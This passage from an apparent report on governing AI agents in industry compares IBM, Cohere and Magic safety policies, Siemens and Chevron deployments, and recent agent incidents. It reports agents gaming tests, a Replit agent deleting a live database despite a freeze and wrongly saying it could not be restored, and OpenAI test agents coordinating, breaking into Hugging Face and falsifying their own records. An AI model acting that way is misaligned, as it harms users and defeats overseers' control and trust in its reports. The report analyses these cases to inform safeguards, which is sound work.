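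IBM's consultants also record an agent's actions and the inputs behind them, then review the full record to check whether each step moved the agent towards its goal. To catch an agent stuck in a loop, they track the time, the amount of text processed and the number of failed attempts for each task. IBM presents loop detection as a way to save computing power, but it would also stop an agent from sending the same steel order repeatedly. IBM's *Agentic AI* (2025), a set of slides, adds alerts and a single catalogue of all the agents a company has in development or use. A catalogue would help with the unauthorised agents that many companies in EY's survey could not detect.

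Cohere's monitoring depends on how the customer installs the model. When customers use Cohere's service, it watches for attempts to obtain harmful output and can revoke an account's access. But many customers choose Cohere because they can run its models on their own servers, where Cohere cannot see their data. It expects these customers to do their own monitoring and works with them to make sure they understand this. If the pump plant installed a private copy, the chief engineer would have bought a secure model but would still have to build or buy the monitoring.

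Cohere's list of deployment risks includes "excessive agency", which means that a model has more freedom to act than it should. Its safeguards include isolated customer environments and barriers against unintended network connections, which would limit how far a misbehaving agent could reach. However, the framework concentrates on the text and code that models produce. It assesses the likelihood and severity of four example harms, none of which involves an action that an agent takes: discriminatory summaries of job applications, insecure code, child sexual abuse material and malware.

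Customers can also set one of Cohere's "Safety Modes". The strict mode blocks profanity, explicit content and violence, which are unlikely to come up when a model is used to move jobs between production lines.

### After an agent has gone wrong

IBM's paper on agents lists non-reversibility as one of their basic characteristics, because an agent that acts on the world may do something nobody can undo. Yet the paper has no procedure for shutting down an agent, restoring earlier data or reporting a failure. It does acknowledge that people may struggle to locate a fault in a system and decide who is responsible, particularly when the parts come from different vendors.

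In Masters of Scale's *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, an interview recorded in 2026, Krishna advised companies to use AI for tasks where mistakes are easy to correct and to avoid uses where an error could mean undoing six months of work. He recommended customer service, where he guessed that people are right 85% of the time and suitably constrained AI about 95%. He also said that a second model should check the first and that uncertain cases should go to a person.

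In the spending model, Krishna's advice on choosing tasks lowers L, the loss from each failure. The advice is sensible, but a company that follows it still needs a shutdown plan. If the pump plant's agents made 10,000 schedule changes a year and got 95% right, 500 would be wrong. A second model that caught 80% of the mistakes would leave 100. It would catch fewer if both models relied on the same out-of-date stock record, because it would approve the errors that record caused.

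Cohere has a channel for outsiders to report security flaws and a programme that pays for such discoveries. Neither commits Cohere to tell customers or regulators when a model has caused harm, and nothing obliges a customer with a private installation to report harm to Cohere. Two factories could therefore have the same failure without either learning about the other.

### Loss of control

IBM takes the possibility of misbehaving agents more seriously than Krishna's forecast might suggest. In February 2025, IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* described AI as "a tool that performs according to how it is developed, trained, tuned, and used". A month later, the Ethics Board's paper warned that agents may use deception to reach a goal, become able to scheme, or misapply what they have learned in new situations. It mostly proposed human review, training methods that adjust a model's values, and software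 that checks its output. The board did not specify what IBM or a client should do if an agent evaded these safeguards.

Kush Varshney, one of the paper's executive sponsors, said of superintelligence in IBM's *New ethics risks courtesy of AI agents?* that "we're still far away", but he considered other risks more imminent. One of his examples was an agent stopping and starting machines in ways its users had not intended.

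Cohere leaves loss of control out of its framework because it prefers to deal with risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It notes that other companies set thresholds for catastrophic risks such as autonomy and self-replication, but objects that studies of those risks often don't explain clearly how harm would come about. For example, it says that research on biological weapons looks at access to information and ignores the other steps an attacker would need to take.

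The objection had some merit in February 2025, but people have since observed loss of control in the incidents of 2026. By its own standard, Cohere should now add it to the framework. The standard also means that a company prepares for a type of failure only after someone has suffered it.

Magic treats the same subject as a threshold, which a model reaches if, given its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and told to do so, it could pay for its own operation through cybercrime and make unlimited copies of itself. Any failure likely to happen in a scheduling office would be much less advanced. METR quotes Magic as saying that its threat models would require strong safeguards at that level, and notes that the policy includes conditions for halting development.

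### Does belief explain the difference?

The three companies fit the prediction that doubters leave loss of control out of their governance documents and believers plan for it. But three companies are weak evidence. If exactly one of them planned for loss of control and belief made no difference, that company would still be the believer one time in three.

The pattern looks weaker across METR's full set of 12 policies. The middle column below shows how many of the nine elements each policy contained in December 2025. The right-hand column shows whether METR listed misalignment, autonomous replication or loss of control among the main threats the policy covers.

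| Company | Elements present, out of nine | Loss of control or similar among main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 9 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 9 | No |
| OpenAI | 9 | No, but under research |
| Microsoft | 9 | Partly ("advanced autonomy") |
| Meta | 9 | No |
| G42 | 9 | No |
| Amazon | 8 | No |
| Magic | 7 | Yes |
| xAI | 6 | Yes |
| Naver | 5 | Yes |
| NVIDIA | 5 | No |
| Cohere | 4 | No |

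Only four policies clearly include loss of control or something like it. Anthropic's is not one of them, although its chief executive has called for slower AI development for safety reasons. Anthropic's policy did cover the automation of AI research, which METR links to the risk of capabilities outpacing oversight. Leaving loss of control off a list of main threats is therefore poor evidence that a company doubts AGI.

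A policy can also cover loss of control without committing the company to much. xAI's policy addresses it with a test of whether a model lies under pressure, but the limit for release is a dishonesty rate below 50%.

Cohere's low count has an explanation besides doubt. METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and several of its nine elements depend on a company defining dangerous capabilities and stopping if a model reaches them. Cohere rejected that approach, so it was bound to score badly on those elements. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields of use. A comparison based on IBM's concerns, such as whether an agent uses only the permissions of its user, might rank Cohere and several frontier labs differently.

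A company's beliefs about AGI seem to make no difference to its commitments on security. Eleven of the 12 policies, including those of Cohere and Magic, include a commitment to protect model weights from theft. The exception is Naver, a Korean internet company, which is one of the four companies whose policies cover loss of control. Cohere also commits to year-round checks of its security controls and strict limits on which employees can access unreleased models.

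### The commercial reason to promise safety

IBM and Cohere sell secure, well-monitored AI, so they would have good reason to promise it even if their leaders had never thought about AGI. After listing the risks of agents, IBM's Ethics Board recommends IBM consulting and four IBM products, including watsonx.governance for assessing agents and Guardium for monitoring security. Some of the features did not exist yet in March 2025, when the board wrote that watsonx.governance "will" detect agents' invented tool calls.

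Krishna makes the sales argument openly. He told financial analysts in October 2026 that the advantage would go to a company that could operate AI "securely, efficiently and sustainably" (Kovar, 2026, *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off*). The IBM Institute for Business Value surveyed 915 executives for a report arguing that companies can profit from investing in AI ethics.

The governance documents mostly fit the idea that companies promise what they can sell and leave out the rest. IBM's documents cover tracing, guardrails and risk assessment, for which it has products, but omit incident reporting, which would mainly bring it bad publicity. Cohere's documents are thorough about private installations, its main attraction for cautious customers. They leave monitoring inside those installations to the buyer, who chose a private installation to keep Cohere out.

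Some of IBM's content fits less well. Its paper discusses job losses and the harm to workers' dignity when they feel that an agent does their job better, which are not obvious reasons to buy agents. IBM also describes an Ethics Board that works with representatives in each business unit to review the company's own proposed uses of AI, under the supervision of a committee of senior leaders. IBM is a large user of agents, with a human resources assistant that resolves about 10.1 million interactions a year, so agent failures harm IBM too. Still, customers cannot tell from the paper how often the reviewers reject a project.

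A company's market position can also explain what its leaders say about AGI. Krishna told the Masters of Scale audience that IBM does not provide foundation models, the large general models that others build on, and that he expects them to become interchangeable commodities. IBM would then earn money by helping customers choose among them. A forecast that ever larger language models will not lead to AGI suits that business. Morgan considers whether Krishna is just envious of NVIDIA's success in AI hardware, but thinks he may simply be being sensible. Magic has the opposite incentive, since investors in a company pursuing AGI want to hear that AGI is achievable.

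The business model could therefore produce both the belief and the promises. IBM may promise control because it sells control software, and doubt that giant models lead to AGI because it doesn't sell them. If so, IBM's promises on agents would change little if Krishna changed his mind about AGI. Separating the effect of belief from that of the business model would require comparing companies with the same business but different beliefs. Cohere and Magic are a closer match than IBM and Magic, since both train models and sell to businesses, but Cohere sells privacy to banks and Magic set out to automate software engineering.

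A promise made for commercial reasons can still be meaningful, because a customer that pays for monitoring can check whether it works and switch suppliers if it doesn't.

### From the supplier's promise to the plant

None of the three companies in the table is a manufacturer writing rules for agents in its own plants. Samsung Electronics is the best-known manufacturer among the 16 original Seoul signatories. It counts as "unstated" on AGI because signing committed it to publishing a safety framework, not to a forecast. The Seoul commitments concern the frontier models a company develops and deploys, so Samsung could honour them in full without promising anything about an agent that schedules work in one of its factories. They would not apply to a pump maker that rents its model, because it has no frontier model of its own.

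For such a firm, the gaps in the suppliers' documents matter. Suppose that one night an agent at the pump plant cancels a maintenance stop on a machine with a worn bearing. If the plant has followed IBM's advice, the agent may lack permission to do this, and if it has permission, a trace will show why it acted. If the plant runs a private copy of Cohere's model, it will have a record only if the chief engineer arranged for one. Magic's thresholds would not apply, because an agent needs no dangerous capabilities to cancel a maintenance stop. IBM, the more detailed of the two doubters, offers the plant the most useful protection here, but no supplier's document specifies who stops the agent or who tells the day shift.

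The pump plant would have to write those rules itself, which would cost less than carrying them out. Neither IBM's paper nor Cohere's framework gives a safety budget, a number of safety staff or how long either company would delay a product. The plant could pay a lawyer $20,000 to draft all six commitments and then buy no controls. In the earlier example, its expected loss would remain $1 million a year and its total cost would rise to $1.02 million.

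A published promise may not bind the company that makes it. IBM's paper ends with a notice that its information comes "as is" and without any warranty, and that IBM's products carry only the warranties in customers' agreements. A chief engineer who wants a binding commitment to IBM's tracing or Cohere's security tests would need to get it into the contract, with a right to see the results.

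## What industrial deployments and agent failures show

Before the pump plant's chief engineer buys an agent, they need to know what it does, what it can change without approval, who watches it and what stops it. Siemens and Chevron have published some of this information about agents they sell or use. Nearly all of it comes from the companies or their suppliers, which have reasons to describe the agents favourably.

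### Siemens: an agent that programs machines

Siemens makes controllers, drives and software for factories. Its chief executive, Roland Busch, says in The Verge's *Siemens CEO Roland Busch’s mission to automate everything* that a third of the world's manufacturing lines run on Siemens controls. In April 2026 the company launched an agent that works inside TIA Portal, the program engineers use to set up Siemens equipment. According to Siemens' product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, the agent can write and test code for the small industrial computers that operate machines, configure drives and networks, and change the properties of many components at once.

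*Making AI real*, a set of slides by Neike, the head of Siemens's factory automation business, uses a welding station as an example. An engineer asks Eigen for a program that clamps the part, checks the clamp, welds, releases the part and signals that the station is ready. The engineer then asks for a quality check that aborts the weld if the current falls too low, and finally for a log of the day's changes. Eigen plans each task, carries it out, checks the result and tries again if it isn't good enough.

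Eigen can therefore draft and redraft a program without approval, but an engineer is supposed to check the program before a machine runs it. In Tech Briefs' *Agentic AI Moves from Hype to Reality in Automation Engineering*, Siemens product manager Girish Arunagiri compares Eigen to a "junior programmer". Blockport's *Siemens launches Eigen AI for automated PLC and HMI engineering* reports that Eigen presents its results for human review and approval.

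Roland Busch says AI on the shop floor "has to be deterministic", according to Washington AI Network's *Siemens AG CEO Roland Busch is Racing to Build AI’s Physical Foundation*. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. Eigen's language model may write a different program each time, but once an engineer has loaded one, the controller follows that program on every weld, including any mistakes in it.

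Eigen checks its own work with tests that it can also write, and those tests can miss errors. Suppose the welding program wrongly ignores any drop in current during the first half-second, but Eigen's test lowers the current halfway through the weld. The program would pass, and an engineer who looked only at the test result would approve it. Bulk changes are also hard to review. Arunagiri gives the example of an instruction to rename switches across more than 100 devices. Few people would read the hundredth line as carefully as the first.

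Siemens Xcelerator Community's *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) says that Eigen was two to five times faster than manual work in a pilot with more than 100 companies, with "up to 80 percent higher solution quality". The post doesn't explain how Siemens measured quality. If the speed claim is right, an engineer who used to write one program a day may have up to five to review. Business Chief's *Why Siemens's CEO Thinks AI Will Shape Company Operations* reports that Roland Busch has also called Eigen's work "production-ready". A busy engineer might check "production-ready" code less closely than a junior programmer's.

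### From writing the program to running the line

Siemens also wants agents to act on running production lines. In the Verge interview, Roland Busch described an agent that receives data from the line, recognises a fault and sends instructions back, as a trained supervisor would. He admitted that running autonomously "is a big word" but said Siemens was getting closer. People would still clear blockages and replace parts, following instructions delivered through smart glasses. A worker who follows the agent's instructions would find it hard to notice if the agent had misdiagnosed the fault.

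An earlier set of slides by the Siemens AI specialist Julian Busch, *Industrial GenAI* (2025), put "unattended operations", in which agents take over adjustments to production, roughly one to three years away.

Roland Busch told The Verge that language models without industrial training get the right answer about 60 or 70% of the time, and that training on data from machines and past repairs raises this to between 95 and 98%. Suppose the pump plant's lines stop 20 times a day. An agent that is right 65% of the time would misjudge seven stoppages a day, while one that is right 95% of the time would misjudge one. That is still about 250 mistakes in a working year that someone has to catch.

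He expects general models to keep improving but never to be good enough for the shop floor without industrial data. Siemens sells AI specialised with such data, so the forecast suits its business. Because the forecast is about factories rather than AGI, Siemens's belief about AGI counts as "unstated". He distrusts general models, as the careful doubter does, but his main remedy is a better model.

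### Chevron: office assistants and inspection robots

The oil company Chevron uses AI in its offices and at its industrial sites. Its chief data and analytics officer, Margery Connor, told Ransbotham and colleagues in 2025 that more than half of its workforce could use AI tools, and therefore agents, through one supplier's platform. She also said, "We always have a human in the loop" to review the output and decide whether it makes sense.

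*Chevron’s CFO on why finance chiefs are defining AI’s business value* (Estrada, 2026) names Microsoft Copilot and Anthropic's Claude among the tools, with uses in forecasting, auditing and investor relations. Review suits this kind of work, because a bad forecast does no harm until someone relies on it. But reviewers learn an AI's typical mistakes from experience, and some of that experience may be out of date by the next model update. Connor said that these updates arrive "every couple of months".

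The agents at Chevron's industrial sites have more to do with physical safety. Chevron sends flying and ground robots to inspect equipment. An operator has traditionally had to verify conditions and go through a permit process before each mission. DataRobot (2026), which supplies the agent software, announced in June that Chevron was using agents to plan missions and assess conditions before and during them. The assessment uses AI models, camera images and readings from the site's existing gas sensors.

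DataRobot's chief executive described this as a shift from "manually approving each mission to continuously assessing conditions in real time". Cari Armpriester, who manages the programme at Chevron, argued that it improves safety because a manual check covers only one moment. A signed permit can't account for a gas leak that starts 40 minutes later, but a continuous check could detect it. But a software flaw could affect every mission at every site that uses the software, whereas one operator's lapse affects one mission.

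DataRobot promises "oversight and control" in its announcement but doesn't say who watches the missions or whether a gas sensor can stop a robot by itself. If the sensor can, it protects people the way the valve on the pump plant's test stand does. If its reading only feeds into the agent's assessment, one mistake by the agent could defeat the protection.

| | Siemens's Eigen | Chevron's office AI | Chevron's inspection agents |
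|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Writes code and configures equipment | Analyses data, forecasts, supports audits | Plans robot missions and assesses conditions |
| What it can do without approval | Draft, test and revise its work | Produce drafts and analyses | Assess conditions, in place of manual approval of each mission |
| Who watches | The engineer who reviews the result | The person who reviews the output | Not specified |
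| What stops it | The engineer rejects the result | The reviewer rejects the output | Not specified, though gas sensors feed into the assessment |
| Main source | Siemens | Chevron executives | DataRobot and Chevron |

Chevron is also "unstated" on AGI. Its finance chief, Eimear Bonner, told Estrada that the key question was how AI could improve performance, not whether it could do a job. *CERAWeek* (Lee, Plautz and Webb, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Mike Wirth, talked about AI streamlining operations and about electricity limiting growth. Chevron is developing power projects for data centres, so it has a commercial interest in AI's growth, whatever its executives expect AI to become.

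### The Replit deletion

Agents far less capable than AGI can do damage. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want. According to Lemkin's public posts, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and was able to recover it.

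The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Replit did not automatically separate the agent's development database from the one that held live records. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate the two. Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan but not change code. Lemkin could recover from the deletion because backups already existed.

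The pump plant could make the same mistake by telling its scheduling agent never to cancel a maintenance stop while leaving it permission to do so. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a test of how well such instructions work, run by the security company Dreadnode. Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs for cheating, such as looking up published solutions. Under the harshest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and four sometimes cheated more when told not to.

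An instruction that prevents three-quarters of the cheating is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add. But withholding a permission works every time, unless the agent finds a way around the restriction. Dreadnode's exercises involved hacking, so the rates for a scheduling agent could be quite different.

Replit's case is not unique. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has published 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, mostly from software developers' sites. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories and counted 622 destructive actions and 237 cases of unauthorised access. It rated 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 121, or 3.4%, as severe.

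The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so the collection can't be used to estimate p. Users may also be less likely to post about trivial failures, which would exaggerate the share of severe ones. Still, the pump plant can use the reports as a list of things to test before release.

### Hugging Face and other people's agents

Agents can harm a company that runs none. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

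OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. While looking for ways to cheat, they discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Some coordinated the rest, assigning work and organising large projects to fool the scoring program.

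Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. They expected the scoring program to read their records and disqualify any agent that had found its answer improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up such a check. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The investigators concluded that stealing solutions was not the main motive, contrary to early coverage such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

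The agents also tried to falsify their own records, and the investigators found that they succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. An industrial firm should therefore not rely on a log the agent writes, such as the summary of changes in Neike's welding example. The pump plant could have its controllers and network record each command separately, then compare those records with the agent's account.

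The investigation has limits. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, but they stand by their findings.

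The spending model leaves out the expected loss from other people's agents. The pump plant could reduce that loss with ordinary cybersecurity, but not by monitoring its own agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Choosing a model is a safety decision

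In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public comparison of how AI models behave in safety tests, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes this test, which covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

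Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores each model by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over its 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as having the highest, 62.8%.

Anyone choosing a model is therefore also choosing a failure rate. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the pump plant's 100 agents has a 1% chance a year of a serious failure unrelated to cheating. Suppose also that cheating adds another 1% if the model cheats in 8% of Gray Swan's runs, and proportionally more or less for other models. With the same loss per failure and effectiveness of safety spending as before, the spending model gives these figures:

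| Model | Runs with cheating | Assumed p | Best safety budget | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.1% | $170,000 | $270,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.5% | $202,000 | $302,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.0% | $230,000 | $330,000 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 3.3% | $281,000 | $381,000 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 7.4% | $361,000 | $461,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 8.9% | $379,000 | $479,000 |

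On these assumptions, and all else being equal, the plant should be willing to pay about $209,000 a year more for the model with the lowest rate than for the one with the highest. The greater danger is switching models without changing the safety budget. If the purchasing department replaced GPT-6.2 Astra with Gemini 3.8 Flash to save on fees and kept the safety budget at $170,000, the total cost would rise to about $975,000.

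The relationship between Gray Swan's scores and failures in a plant is unknown. Its scenarios may lead agents to cheat more often than a production schedule would, and some cheating is harmless. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more worried about high-stakes uses. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability tests and warns that a model pursuing a goal by unauthorised means may cause harm in deployment.

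A model's developer is not a reliable predictor of its score. Google's models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and an OpenAI model has the lowest rate, even though the company's earlier models had broken into Hugging Face four months before. A firm that receives a new version every couple of months, as Chevron does, would need to check each version's score.

Some firms also have less choice of model than the table suggests. InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst performers. A manufacturer that wants to keep its designs on its own servers may prefer an open-weight model, and would then need stronger controls. A buyer of Eigen depends on Siemens's choice of models. Roland Busch says the company uses different language models for different purposes and trains them further. The buyer could ask which models Eigen uses and whether Siemens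 has run a test like Gray Swan's on them since the extra training.

Even a model with a low score may behave worse in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw a cheat accepted went on to cheat themselves. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

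If the pump plant's 100 agents share a record of past schedules, one false entry could lead the other agents to make more false entries. The planner who finds it should both correct the schedule and remove the entry from the shared record. The spending model treats failures as independent, so it would understate the risk for agents that learn from one another.

### What the people responsible believed

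Separating live data from test data, keeping independent logs and comparing models' cheating rates all respond to failures that agents have already caused. Like the protections that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, these measures don't require a belief in AGI. But someone who expects agents to stay as they are may guard against an accidental deletion and ignore the possibility that 100 agents will coordinate to hide one. The Hugging Face incident makes that possibility harder to dismiss, although it involved far more agents than a plant runs, and they had been set to work on hacking.

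The incident also counts against the simplest version of the neglect argument, because OpenAI's stated purpose is to build AGI and it still failed to contain its agents. But few doubters run tens of thousands of hacking agents at once, so we don't know whether a doubter with the same exposure would have done better. Public accounts attribute the Replit deletion to access and design, and those explanations would be the same whatever Lemkin or Replit's engineers thought about AGI. Siemens and Chevron are both classed as "unstated" on AGI, so their deployments can't show how doubt or belief affects control.

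This set of cases depends on what was publicized. Siemens says it tested Eigen with more than 100 companies, but its launch publicity quotes a few satisfied ones. The Replit deletion became famous because an investor with a large audience posted about it as it happened. A factory whose agent spoiled a week of production would have strong reason not to disclose it. Gray Swan's results are less selective because it publishes all of them, but they describe models in a test, not firms.

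To build a better record, firms would need to report ordinary failures as well as spectacular ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. If industrial firms did the same, investigators could also ask the people who approved the agent what they had expected it to do and what they had expected of AI in general. Those people would need to write down their expectations before the agent started work, because after a failure people tend to remember having had doubts.
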